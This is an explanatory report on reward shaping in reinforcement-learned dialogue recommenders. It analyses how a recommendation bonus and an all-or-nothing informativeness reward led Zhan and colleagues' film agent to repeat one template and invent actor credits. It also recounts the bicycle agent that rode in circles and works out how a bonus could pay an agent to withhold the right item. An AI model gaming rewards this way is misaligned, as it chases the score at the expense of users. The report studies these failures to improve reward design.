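# Reward shaping in dialogue agents: how bonuses for recommending and for informativeness lead to repetition

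## How a dialogue agent is trained on rewards

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person in text or speech to answer questions, complete a task such as booking a table, recommend a film or just chat. Engineers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent holds many conversations, a scoring rule awards points for what it does, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. People often write the scoring rule by hand. It might give a few points for each recommendation, add more for informative words, and deduct some for reusing a sentence pattern. Rules like these can teach an agent to produce nearly the same sentence at every turn, as Zhan and colleagues found with a film recommender.

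### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of a conversation is the Markov decision process, which describes step-by-step decisions. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to agents that help users with tasks. At turn $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The user's reply moves the conversation to the next state. For the agent, the user is the environment, much as the board and the opponent are for a chess program.

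The state holds whatever the agent needs from the conversation so far. For an agent that writes free text, this is often the transcript itself, but a state can also hold very little. In *SAPIENT*, Du, Peng and Ning (2024) built a conversational recommender, a dialogue agent that learns what a user wants and suggests items. Its state records the attribute values the user has accepted (a medium price range, for instance) and the values and items the user has rejected. It doesn't need to record accepted items, because the conversation ends when the user accepts one.

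The dialogue policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from the state. It is usually a neural network, and it usually gives probabilities: $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards from a given turn to the end of the dialogue:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

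The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most of the task-oriented work that Kwan and colleagues surveyed uses a similar hand-set reward: a large positive number for a successful dialogue, a large negative one for a failure, and a small deduction per turn to keep conversations short. Suppose each of the first four turns earns −1 and the fifth completes the task and earns 20. The return from the first turn is then 16 without discounting, and about 9.7 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The opening question earned only −1 itself, but its return includes the reward for the success it led to, so an agent can learn to ask before it recommends. The drawback is that small rewards at every turn also add up, so ten turns at 2 points each match a success worth 20.

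The sign of a reward term depends on what the agent is for. Gao, Galley and Li (2018) point out in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* that a task-completing agent should use as few turns as possible, while designers of social chatbots try to increase the number of turns, which they use to measure engagement. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce combined both purposes. It had more than 230 skills, most of them for answering questions or completing tasks, and each skill could shorten a conversation. Its designers optimised the expected number of turns over the long run, on the theory that a useful assistant keeps people coming back.

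### Choosing an act and choosing the words

"Action" can mean two different things. Gao and colleagues describe the typical task-oriented agent as a chain of four modules: one interprets the user's words, one updates the state, the policy selects the next action, and a generator turns that action into a sentence. In this design the action is a dialogue act, which consists of a type, such as "ask" or "recommend", and details, such as which film. The wording is left to the generator, which may be just a set of templates with a slot for the item. Du and colleagues use one network to choose between asking and recommending and a second to pick the particular attribute or item.

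In an end-to-end agent, a single network maps the conversation directly to a reply, and the action is the text. A designer can treat each token (a word or a piece of one) as a separate action, or the whole reply as a single action. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many implementations for language models treat the whole reply as one action and set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, because the goal is to improve the complete reply.

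A reward can change only what the policy controls. If the policy picks dialogue acts and a separate generator writes the sentences, a bonus for recommending can make the agent recommend too often, but it doesn't affect the quality of the sentences. If the policy writes the words itself, the bonus can also change the phrasing, pushing it toward whatever phrase is most reliably counted as a recommendation.

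### REINFORCE, baselines and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights directly, making sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of the policy. REINFORCE estimates the direction in which to move the weights as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

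The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action $a_t$ more probable in the state $s_t$, and the return $G_t$ scales that change. The agent holds a batch of conversations, and the algorithm computes the return from each turn onward and moves the weights a small step along the average of the products of these two factors. The agent then holds new conversations with the updated weights, and the process repeats.

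The formula does not include how users respond. Users affect which conversations occur, but their behaviour does not depend on the policy's weights, so its term drops out of the gradient. This makes training possible without an equation for user behaviour, which does not exist. The algorithm receives only one number per action, so a point for a satisfied user counts the same as a point for a stock phrase.

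Plain REINFORCE is noisy. Say the agent samples two replies in the same situation, with returns of 11 and 9. The update pushes both of them up, the better one slightly harder. Over many samples this comes out right, because probabilities must sum to one and a reply can gain only at the expense of others. In a small batch, though, whichever reply happened to come up gets a boost. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, typically an estimate of the return to expect from that state, and to use the difference $G_t - b(s_t)$, the advantage, in place of $G_t$. With a baseline of 10, the first reply gets +1 and the second −1. The subtraction does not bias the result, since its average contribution is zero:

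$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

This holds as long as the baseline depends on the state alone and not on the chosen action.

Where should the baseline come from? One answer is to train a second network, a critic, to predict the return. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) describes such critics as a known source of instability and bias. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work), scores them all, and uses the group's average as the baseline:

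$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. All tokens in a response get the same advantage. A response is judged only relative to the others in its group, and dividing by the standard deviation puts the differences in reward on a common scale, however small they were.

### Fixed menus and free text

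*User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) divides conversational recommenders into two types. Attribute-based recommenders rely on fixed templates, so their conversations feel mechanical, while generation-based recommenders use a language model to write the reply.

*SAPIENT* uses an attribute-based agent. At each turn the agent asks about attribute values or recommends items, until the user accepts an item or the conversation reaches its turn limit. Once the agent has asked about a value, the system removes that value from the candidates and keeps only the items that still fit the user's answers. The agent therefore cannot ask the same question twice in a conversation, even if a badly set reward would favour it. A free-text recommender has no such list, so unless its designers add a rule at generation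 time, only the reward and the training data discourage it from repeating itself.

These agents seldom start reinforcement learning from nothing, because a policy with random weights almost never succeeds and so has almost nothing to learn from. Gao and colleagues recommend training the agent to imitate human conversations first and improving it by reinforcement afterwards, and Xiang and colleagues train their language-model recommender in the same order. A free-text agent has therefore already learned from its training data to use some phrasings more than others before it receives its first reward.

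### Simulated users

Both families need far more conversations than people will hold with a half-trained agent. Reinforcement learning on a language model can run through thousands or millions of batches, and Kwan and colleagues describe training with real users as expensive and slow. Designers therefore have the agent talk to a user simulator, a program that plays the user. An agenda-based simulator draws a random goal, keeps a stack of things to say and to find out, and works through the stack by fixed rules. Data-driven simulators instead learn from recorded human conversations how to generate the user's next reply. Many recent ones are large language models.

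For recommenders, the simulator's rules can be very short. The simulator in *Research on Conversational Recommender System Considering Consumer Types* (2025) starts from a real record of a user and an item, and treats that item as the target. It accepts a list of recommendations only if the list contains the target, and it confirms an attribute only if the target has it. Neither rule depends on the agent's phrasing, so the simulator responds to a repeated sentence exactly as it did the first time. The agent therefore loses no reward for monotony unless the designer adds a penalty. The simulator's acknowledged limitations include user memory, which a person needs to become bored by repetition.

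Researchers have tried to make simulated users less rigid. *Interplay* (2026) traces unrealistic, constrained conversations to simulators that are given the target item in advance. Its own simulators are given only the attributes the user wants, so they can accept any of several suitable suggestions, and they reach success rates of 93–95% without leaking the target. Language-model simulators can also misjudge what the user wants. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a simulator wrongly infers that the user wants a comedy, and the recommendations then drift further from the user's real taste with each turn. They first train their own simulator to write feedback, predict the target and its attributes, and judge whether a given item is the target.

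Any such flaw can also go unnoticed, because researchers often test the finished policy against a simulator as well. Kwan and colleagues warn that a gap remains between simulator scores and human judgement.

### Reward shaping and reward hacking

A reward that comes only at the end of a conversation gives the algorithm little to learn from, particularly early in training, when nearly every conversation fails. Reward shaping adds reward terms for intermediate behaviour to make the final goal easier to learn. A recommendation bonus rewards the agent for making a recommendation, whether or not the user accepts it. An informativeness reward is given for content that a rule or grader classifies as informative, and a repetition penalty lowers the reward when the agent reuses wording, a template, an item or a question. Kwan and colleagues cite work from 2013 in which Ferreira and Lefèvre derived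 an extra reward from the user's social cues, which they defined by hand. This reward needed no additional annotated data, but the cues did not transfer well to other domains.

Every shaping term is a guess about what helps, and a policy can score well on the written reward without doing what its designer wanted, which is called reward hacking. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute saw this when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point and collected reward whenever it moved towards the goal. A penalty for riding away that matched the reward for approaching would have removed the gain from circling. Potential-based shaping generalises this idea and leaves the best policy unchanged. A recommendation bonus has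 the same flaw as the bicycle reward, since the agent can collect it repeatedly without getting any nearer to a film that the user wants to see.

### Four kinds of repetition

"Repetition" covers several different faults, and a measure that catches one can miss the others entirely.

- Repetition within one utterance is the easiest to spot. The reply loops on a word or a phrase, as in "a great, great, great film".
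- Repetition across the turns of a dialogue can consist of replies that each read perfectly well. The trouble is that turn after turn follows the same template, such as "[film] is a good comedy", with a new title in the slot.
- Repetition across users leaves no trace in a single transcript. Nobody hears the same line twice, but everybody hears the same lines, and only a comparison between conversations will show it. At the extreme the policy gives nearly the same response whatever the input, a state known as template collapse.
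- Repetition of items or questions concerns content and not wording. An agent might recommend one popular film to everybody in fresh and fluent sentences, or ask about genre three times in three different ways. Counting repeated words will not find this.

Some repetition is useful. An agent that books a table should read back the date, time and number of guests, even though the user has just supplied them, because an uncaught mistake could send the user on the wrong evening. The agent should also ask again when an answer was unclear or the user has changed their mind, but *SAPIENT* prevents this by removing every value already asked about. Two people with the same taste should often get the same film recommendation. A crude repetition penalty discourages all of these, so its designer has to work out beforehand which repeats the task needs.

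## A film recommender that learned to repeat one sentence

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a film recommender in *User Simulator Assisted Open-ended Conversational Recommendation System*, giving it points for recommending a film and for using informative words, and deducting points when it reused a template. Despite the penalty, the agent learned to repeat sentences like "[film] is a good comedy" from turn to turn. It still did well by the usual measures, finding a film the user liked in almost twice as many conversations as before training. Zhan and colleagues discuss the repetition in an appendix, beside the training reward curves.

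### ReDial and the base model

The training data came from ReDial, a collection of 10,006 film conversations written by pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One worker, the seeker, described what they wanted to watch, and the other recommended films. Afterwards, the seeker reported whether they had seen each film mentioned and whether they liked it. Seekers liked more than 95% of the films, so the data contain few examples of unsuccessful recommendations.

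The conversations average 18.2 turns, and the recommenders mention 35,421 films, or about 3.5 per conversation. If the two workers alternated, a recommender had about nine turns and named a film in fewer than half of them. The other turns were greetings, questions and chat.

Zhan and colleagues built their agent from NTRD, which was introduced in *Learning Neural Templates for Recommender Dialogue System* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2021). NTRD writes a reply in two steps. First, a template writer produces the sentence word by word, with a placeholder wherever a film belongs. Then an item selector fills each placeholder from a ranked list of candidates, using the conversation so far and the other words in the template, so words like "romantic" and "funny" can influence the choice of film. Both parts learned by imitating conversations in ReDial, and the trained template writer always picks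 the most probable next word.

To train the template writer, Liang and colleagues replaced every film title in the conversations with the same placeholder. This made the agent recommend more. NTRD scored 66.77 on their item ratio, which measures how many items the replies contain, while its predecessor KGSF scored 31.5. Liang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the smaller vocabulary, which makes the placeholder more probable at each step. So the agent already named films often before a bonus for recommending was added.

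The two-step design also determines what each reward can change. The template writer controls whether a reply contains a film, and therefore whether the agent recommends, asks or chats, while the item selector only chooses which film to insert.

### The simulated user

Zhan and colleagues built their user simulator on NTRD as well and trained it on the human conversations in ReDial. Each simulated user has a list of films, namely those that a real seeker liked in one ReDial conversation. Three additions to NTRD make the simulator's replies depend on the user's tastes:

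- The network receives two facts about the film the agent has just recommended, whether the user has seen it and whether the user likes it.
- An extra attention layer gives the network access to the films on the user's list, so that the simulated user can bring one up unprompted.
- The simulator can name only films on the list and the film that the agent has just recommended.

In one test, the agent asked about *The Avengers*, which the user's profile marked as seen and liked. Without the additions, the simulator replied that it had not seen the film. With them, it replied that it had and that it also liked *Iron Man 2*.

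If the agent recommends a film that the real seeker never rated, the simulator treats it as unseen and copies the like-or-dislike label of the most similar film the seeker did rate. Since seekers liked nearly everything, the copied label will usually be "like", and the simulated user will seldom object. The reward is stricter and counts a film as liked only if it is on the user's list. The simulated user can therefore respond warmly to a film for which the agent gets no reward.

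### Separate rewards for the film and the wording

Each training conversation begins with an opening from ReDial and runs for at most five turns. Zhan and colleagues treat each whole reply as one action and train the agent with REINFORCE, without a baseline. As printed, their formula scales the update for every reply by the total reward of the conversation, not by the reward from that turn onward, so each reply also gets credit for reward earned by earlier replies.

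The rewards have five terms, and each term trains only one of the agent's two components.

| Event | Points | Component it trains |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended film is on the user's list | 5 | Item selector |
| The user dislikes the recommended film | 0 | Item selector |
| The reply recommends a film | 1 | Template writer |
| The reply contains an informative word | 5 | Template writer |
| The reply reuses a template | −5 | Template writer |

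These values come from the appendix and don't quite match the main text, where Zhan and colleagues describe the reward for a disliked film as negative. In the appendix it is 0, so the agent isn't penalized for a bad recommendation. They also call the repetition penalty "slightly negative", although at 5 points it is as large as the biggest bonus. Anyone who rebuilt the reward from the main text alone would probably get a different one.

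To keep training stable, Zhan and colleagues froze one component while they trained the other. They trained the item selector for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the template writer for 40 at a thousandth of the selector's learning rate. Each epoch took about an hour on one graphics processor.

Because of this separation, the template writer earns the same reward whether the user loves or hates the recommended film. Raising the reward for a liked film from 5 to 50 would not change the template writer's sentences. Yet the template writer also decides when to recommend, and it learned to do so without any extra reward for questions that would have improved the next recommendation.

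Zhan and colleagues compiled a list of non-informative words by frequency, leaving out words about a film's attributes, such as genres and actors' names. A reply earns 5 points if it contains at least one word that is not on the list. They wanted the agent to explain its choice, for example by pointing out that a film shares an actor with one of the user's favourites, but a single genre word is enough to earn the points. As they word the rule, it also covers replies that recommend nothing, so a question like "Do you like scary movies?" could earn the 5 points too. A recommendation containing the word "scary" would still earn one point more than that question.

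Zhan and colleagues don't state when two templates count as the same. If only exact matches count, the agent can avoid the penalty by changing "good" to "great". They also don't say whether the penalty applies to repeated replies that don't mention a film, such as "I hope you enjoy them!"

### What the points add up to over five turns

The totals below are this report's own arithmetic, based on the values published by Zhan and colleagues, who do not calculate totals for a whole conversation. The arithmetic assumes that every reply recommends a film and contains an informative word, and so earns 6 points before any penalty.

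Over five turns, five different templates earn 5 × 6 = 30 points. Using one template five times earns 6 for the first use and 6 − 5 = 1 for each of the four repeats, for a total of 10. Each additional template adds 5 points, so two templates earn 15 and three earn 20.

| Size of the penalty | Five templates | One template five times | Each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 (the published value) | 30 | 10 | 1 |
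| 6 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 30 | −2 | −2 |

Without a penalty for repetition, variety and repetition earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to learn a second template. Any penalty makes variety the better policy. Under the published reward, repeating one sentence lost 20 of the 30 available points, but training still converged on it.

The penalty of 5 was also too small to make a repeat score worse than a turn that earns nothing. A repeated sentence collects 1 point for recommending and 5 for informativeness, so the penalty would have to exceed 6. A penalty of 5 cancels only the informativeness reward, so the fifth "[film] is a good comedy" still adds a point to the conversation. Because the first use isn't penalized, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5 to bring a whole conversation built on one template below 0.

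The same arithmetic may explain why the agent ended up with this kind of sentence. One of the base model's stock lines was "[film] is a good one". If none of its words counts as informative, five uses would earn 1 − 4 − 4 − 4 − 4 = −15. Replacing "one" with "comedy" would raise the total to 10, a gain of 25 points from changing one word. Learning four more uninformative templates instead would raise it to 5, a gain of 20 points for much more learning. The agent made the easier change and added a genre word.

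### What the training converged on

Zhan and colleagues plotted the average reward every 2,000 training steps. The item selector's curve levelled off quickly, which they attribute to the limited number of films it can choose from. The template writer has an unlimited number of possible sentences, and its training was much less stable, so they gave it a small learning rate and more steps. Its total reward also rose and then levelled off. At that point, its informativeness reward was high and its repetition reward was low, which means the agent was earning the bonus while also being penalized for repetition. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the agent repeatedly producing simple sentences like "good comedy".

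Zhan and colleagues blame the repetition on the informativeness reward, which is all or nothing. A sentence that calls a film "a good sci-fi" gets 5 points, and so does one that describes it as the story of a human looking for another habitable planet. The second gives the user much more information, but the agent gets no extra points for it. They planned to replace the rule with one that measures how informative a sentence is.

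This explains why the sentences were thin, but not why they were the same. An agent could call one film a good comedy, ask whether the user has seen a certain thriller, and suggest a third film to anyone who likes musicals. All of these are thin, and five such sentences would earn the full 30 points. Varied sentences already earned more than repeated ones, but the agent didn't learn to vary them, probably because a policy-gradient method can only reinforce sentences that the agent happens to produce. A graded informativeness reward would give more points to a richer sentence, but the agent might still use one rich sentence every time.

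Zhan and colleagues added the penalty after noticing during their experiments that the agent was reusing templates to recommend different films. They don't report how much it helped.

### Gains in accuracy and informativeness

The main test of the trained agent was its success rate, the share of simulated conversations in which it recommended at least one film on the user's list before the turn limit. This rose from 26.7% to 50.5%. Zhan and colleagues also tested versions trained with only one group of rewards. In the table below, Distinct-n measures diversity by counting different n-word sequences relative to the amount of text. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigns higher probability to human-written replies.

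| Version of the agent | Success rate | Distinct-2 | Distinct-4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTRD before reinforcement learning | 26.7% | 0.569 | 0.940 | 6.41 |
| Rewards for liked films only | 49.8% | 0.449 | 0.807 | 6.41 |
| Rewards for wording only | 29.9% | 0.671 | 1.169 | 6.23 |
| Both | 50.5% | 0.528 | 1.010 | 6.23 |

Almost all of the gain in success rate came from training the item selector, which alone raised it to 49.8%. Training the template writer with the wording rewards added only 0.7 percentage points.

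The diversity scores are harder to interpret. Rewards for liked films lowered distinct-2 from 0.569 to 0.449, although the template writer was frozen and its perplexity did not change. Only the titles in the slots could have changed, so the item selector probably chose from a smaller range of films and repeated them more often. The wording rewards raised distinct-2 to 0.671, even though they led to the repeated template.

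Both results can be true because the test used single replies to human-written conversations. It did not measure how the agent's replies follow one another in a conversation it has to continue itself. According to *Towards a Unified Conversational Recommendation System* (2023), earlier work in this field counted the distinct sequences in all replies together and then averaged over sentences. A score can therefore exceed 1, and longer sentences alone can raise it.

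Three workers also read 100 randomly chosen conversation openings with each model's next reply and rated the replies from 0 to 2. Average informativeness rose from 0.46 to 0.79 and fluency from 1.44 to 1.65. The workers agreed more on informativeness (an intraclass correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on fluency (0.49). The improvement looks real, but 0.79 is still below the middle of the scale. The workers also saw only one reply per conversation, so they could not see that the next one would be much the same.

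The 50.5% success rate also calls for caution because some of the successes may well be films the user had already mentioned. The user's list includes films that the user names during the conversation, and Zhan and colleagues describe no step that excludes them, so an agent can apparently score by repeating one. Kostric and Balog (2026), in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset*, found that in 11.83% of ReDial's test turns the film counted as correct had already come up. They re-tested seven recommenders and attributed nearly half of the reported accuracy to repeating such films. Their figure can't simply be applied to the 50.5%, because they did not test NTRD and they measured accuracy turn by turn.

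Even in 2023, reinforcement learning was not the most effective way to improve such an agent. MESE, a recommender built on a pre-trained language model and trained without reinforcement learning, named the same film as the human recommender in 6.4% of cases, against 3.2% for the fully trained NTRD, and had higher diversity scores. Zhan and colleagues did not use pre-trained language models in their own training because running an agent and a simulator together took too much memory. More recent work, such as *USB-Rec* (2025), does train them with reinforcement learning. The language model writes several candidate replies, and a simulated user scores them. Those scores yield pairs of better and worse replies for training, so the wording does depend on the simulated user's scores.

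### The sample conversations

In the appendix's two conversations between the trained agent and the simulator, the agent recommends a film in all ten of its turns and never asks what the user wants. Human recommenders in ReDial named a film in fewer than half of their turns.

In the first conversation the agent calls *Black Panther* "a great comedy movie", then calls *The Avengers*, *Spider-Man* and *Die Hard* "a great movie" and *Taken* "a classic". In the second it opens with a question, "Have you seen Porky's?", then describes three comedies as "great" or "good" and again ends by calling *Taken* "a classic". Nine of the ten replies follow the pattern "[film] is a ...". The number that drew the penalty depends on the matching rule, which is undocumented. An exact match would catch few of them, since changing an adjective or adding an actor makes a new template.

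The agent also recommends a film that has already come up in the conversation. The opening, taken from ReDial, mentions *Spider-Man* before the agent's first turn, and the simulated user replies that they have seen it and liked it. Two turns after its first recommendation, the agent recommends *Spider-Man* anyway. Under the published rules, this earns the item selector 5 points because the film is on the user's list.

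Some of the added detail is false. The agent recommends *Animal House* as a comedy with Kevin Hart and, in another example, credits *The Naked Gun* to Jennifer Lawrence, though neither actor is in the film named. It does get Bradley Cooper right for *The Hangover*. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge these errors and describe them as a general limit of current recommenders, but their reward makes such errors more likely because it counts an actor's name as an informative word whether or not the name is correct. The agent also writes the template, including the actor's name, before it chooses the film. The item selector can take the name into account, but its reward depends only on whether the film is on the user's list.

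These two conversations probably make the agent's choice of films look better than it usually is. All ten recommendations are on the users' lists, covering five of the eight films on one list and five of the nine on the other. The corresponding recall across the whole test was only 12.2%. The simulator also makes an error when the base model recommends *Pineapple Express*. The simulated user replies that they have not seen it, although their profile marks it as seen.

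### Repetition before reinforcement learning

The appendix shows that the base model also repeats itself in the same two situations. This model was trained without any reward for recommending or for informative words. In one conversation it recommends two films, remarks that it has not seen "that one", and then says "I hope you enjoy them!" twice in a row. In the other it says three times that it has not seen a film and asks whether it is good, including twice in a row at the end. Zhan and colleagues describe such conversations as stuck in an infinite loop.

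NTRD looks better in the sample conversations that Liang and colleagues published, where the user's lines come from a person. Its replies vary, and it says goodbye when the user does. With the simulator, the base model talks to a partner built on the same design, which also tends to answer that it has not seen a film. Both models generate each new line from the conversation so far, including any repeated lines, so some of the looping may come from pairing two models of the same design.

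So the rewards cannot be the only cause of the repetition. They changed what the agent repeated, from small talk to recommendations with a genre word, and the simulated user did not model boredom, so it did nothing to discourage the repetition. How much each reward term contributed is unknown, because Zhan and colleagues removed the three wording terms together in their ablation and did not test the recommendation bonus, the informativeness reward and the repetition penalty separately.

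## Setting the bonus for making recommendations

The film recommender of Zhan and colleagues earned a point for every recommendation, whether or not the user liked the film, and in the sample conversations it never asked what the user wanted. A designer who also wants the agent to ask questions has to set several rewards and penalties. The agent can earn points for every recommendation, or only for those the user accepts. It can also lose points for a rejected recommendation or for a question that yields nothing useful. The designer also has to decide how much to penalize a long conversation and how to score one in which the user gives up. Training compares whole conversations, so a bonus that is small compared with the reward for success can still change which kind of conversation earns the most points.

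### A common reward for asking and recommending

Du and colleagues use five rewards for SAPIENT, which recommends items in lists of ten.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts a recommended item | 1 |
| The user accepts an attribute value | 0.01 |
| The user rejects a recommendation | −0.1 |
| The user rejects an attribute value | −0.1 |
| The conversation reaches its limit of 15 turns | −0.3 |

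This reward has no bonus for making a recommendation. A recommendation earns points only if the user accepts it, and a failed one loses a tenth as many points as a successful one earns.

The reward values predate SAPIENT. Du and colleagues cite two sources for them, the 2022 paper on MCMIPL, a recommender that asks multiple-choice questions, and, going by their reference list, a 2020 conference tutorial by Lei and colleagues. Lei also published EAR and SCPR that year, two systems that choose between asking and recommending, and one of those seems a likelier origin for a table of rewards. Du and colleagues list the values without explaining their sizes.

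Even without a recommendation bonus, these reward sizes can penalize a good question more than a bad recommendation. An accepted attribute value earns 0.01 and a rejected one loses 0.1, so a question about a single value loses reward on average unless the user says yes more than 91% of the time. Multiple-choice questions can lose much more, because Du and colleagues add up the rewards for all the values on offer. In one of their examples, the agent asks for a star rating from one to five and the user picks four and five. The answer is clear and useful, but by their formula the agent receives 2 × 0.01 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.28, almost as large a penalty as for running out of turns. A failed list of ten items appears to lose only 0.1, since they describe adding up rewards for attribute values but not for items. The agent benefits from asking such a question only if the answer leads to a better recommendation.

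Delay, on the other hand, barely reduces the return. The discount factor is 0.999, so a success on the fifteenth turn contributes only about 1.4% less than one on the first. Long conversations reduce the return mainly through the rejections along the way.

SAPIENT still learned to mix questions and recommendations. Its most common patterns include two questions followed by two recommendations, and one or two further questions after a failed recommendation. In a case study of one randomly chosen user looking for a nightlife venue, it asked three questions and succeeded with its first recommendation, while MCMIPL made repeated failed recommendations. If MCMIPL was trained with the same five reward values, as the citation suggests, the reward alone does not determine how often an agent recommends. SAPIENT also simulates how a conversation might continue before learning from it, which helps it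 learn that a penalized question can lead to a higher reward later.

### The bonus at which asking stops paying

The following example shows how large a recommendation bonus would have to be to discourage an agent from asking questions. It uses Du and colleagues' rewards, but the probabilities are invented and the totals are not theirs.

Suppose there is time for two actions. A recommendation made straight away succeeds with probability 0.2. If the agent asks about an attribute first, the user accepts the attribute with probability 0.7, and a recommendation then succeeds with probability 0.5, whatever the answer was. To keep the sums short, there is no discounting and no penalty for running out of turns. Asking and then recommending is worth

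$$(0.7 \times 0.01 - 0.3 \times 0.1) + (0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.1) = -0.023 + 0.45 = 0.427$$

A single immediate recommendation is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. If it fails, which happens 80% of the time, the agent can try again with the same chance of success. Recommending up to twice is therefore worth

$$0.12 + 0.8 \times 0.12 = 0.216$$

Asking first is worth about twice as much. Now add a flat bonus $b$ for each recommendation, accepted or not. The agent that asks first makes one recommendation and gets 0.427 + $b$. The agent that doesn't ask makes 1.8 recommendations on average and gets 0.216 + 1.8$b$. The two are equal at

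$$b = \frac{0.427 - 0.216}{1.8 - 1} \approx 0.26$$

With any larger bonus, the agent earns more by skipping the question, although its chance of finding a suitable item falls from 50% to 36%. Raising a bonus for accepted recommendations always makes asking more attractive, because the agent receives on average 50% of that bonus if it asks and 36% if it doesn't.

A designer can do the same calculation for any two policies by dividing the difference in their average reward, measured without the bonus, by the difference in the average number of recommendations they make. The designer can estimate all four averages by running both policies against a user simulator before training.

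Longer conversations lower the break-even bonus. With the same probabilities but a limit of 15 turns, an agent that asks once and then recommends until it succeeds makes about 2 recommendations on average, while one that recommends from the start makes about 4.8. The break-even bonus drops from 0.26 to about 0.11. A bonus that did no harm in short training conversations could therefore change the agent's behaviour once the designer raises the turn limit.

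A bonus above 0.1 causes a worse problem because it exceeds the penalty for a rejection, so every failed recommendation yields a net reward. With a bonus of 0.2, an agent that already knows the right item scores 1.2 points by recommending it immediately, which ends the conversation. If it recommends 14 wrong items first and the right one on the last turn, it scores 14 × 0.1 + 1.2 = 2.6. The agent gains by withholding the answer, much as the bicycle agent gained by riding in circles. If the designer uses a bonus for attempts at all, it should therefore stay below the penalty for a rejection.

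### What happened when the reward for success was larger

The opposite approach is to leave out the bonus and increase the reward for success. Sun and Zhang (2018) tested this in *Conversational Recommender System* with an agent that recommended restaurants from the review site Yelp. The agent could ask about category, state, city, price range and rating. It could recommend only once, because the recommendation ended the conversation.

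Each turn cost 1 point, and a failed recommendation or a user who quit cost 10. A success earned up to 40 points, depending on how high the right restaurant came in the list:

$$r = C \, \frac{K - \tau + 1}{K}$$

Here $C$ is the maximum reward, $\tau$ is the restaurant's position and $K$ is the number of items the simulated user will look through before giving up. With their usual settings of $C = 40$ and $K = 30$, the agent earned 40 points if the restaurant was in first place and 1.3 if it was in thirtieth. As a fraction of the maximum reward for a success, the penalty for a failed recommendation was 0.25, two and a half times as large as in SAPIENT, and the penalty for each turn was 0.025.

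Sun and Zhang first trained the policy to imitate a rule that asked about every attribute still unknown, then trained it further with REINFORCE. The trained agent needed fewer turns than the rule and succeeded about as often.

| Policy | Average turns | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend after one question | 1.0 | 2.3% | −9.3 |
| Recommend after four questions | 3.5 | 82.1% | 20.6 |
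| Ask about every attribute | 4.4 | 84.4% | 20.7 |
| Trained agent | 3.7 | 85.0% | 21.8 |

In this setting, the agent had only one chance to recommend, and recommending early was bound to fail, so it had a strong incentive to ask questions first. It learned to skip only the unnecessary ones.

They then varied $C$ and $K$. As $C$ grew, the trained agent's conversations became longer and its success rate rose. Sun and Zhang explain that a larger reward for success made it worth spending more turns on gathering information. The ratio between this reward and the penalty for each turn therefore controls how much an agent asks. The average reward rose too, but this is weak evidence of improvement because $C$ is part of the reward. Raising $K$ also increased the success rate, but a larger $K$ makes the task easier because the user reads further down the list. The trained agent did better than the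 rule at every setting they tried. Other ways of discounting a low position in the list made little difference, with success rates between 84.9% and 85.8%.

These results come from simulated users, and people were much harder to satisfy. Sun and Zhang also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk study a Yelp user's past restaurants and then play the part of that user. The trained agent succeeded in 30 of 104 conversations, or 29%, compared with 85% in simulation. The rule succeeded in 23, and a gap of seven conversations could easily be chance. Sun and Zhang didn't test different rewards on people, so the study doesn't show whether a larger $C$ would have made real users happier or just led the agent to ask them more questions.

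### When the recommendation is a list

A recommender built on a large language model can return a whole list of titles at once. In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to do this for film conversations from Reddit. These models answer every conversation with a ranked list and never ask a question, so the designer has to decide how much to reward each additional title.

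A title scores 1 if the user responded well to that film in the original conversation and it has not already appeared higher in the list. All other titles score 0, including those outside the catalogue. Zhu and colleagues add two penalties for lists of the wrong length. If the model stops early, the missing places score 0 and the end-of-list marker gets a penalty. If the model exceeds the requested number, each surplus title gets a penalty. Without this second penalty, surplus titles would score 0 and the model would have no reason to stop.

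The reward does not separately penalize a repeated title. A repeat scores the same as a new title that is wrong, and it takes a place that another film could have filled. How strongly this discourages repetition depends on how the training method assigns credit.

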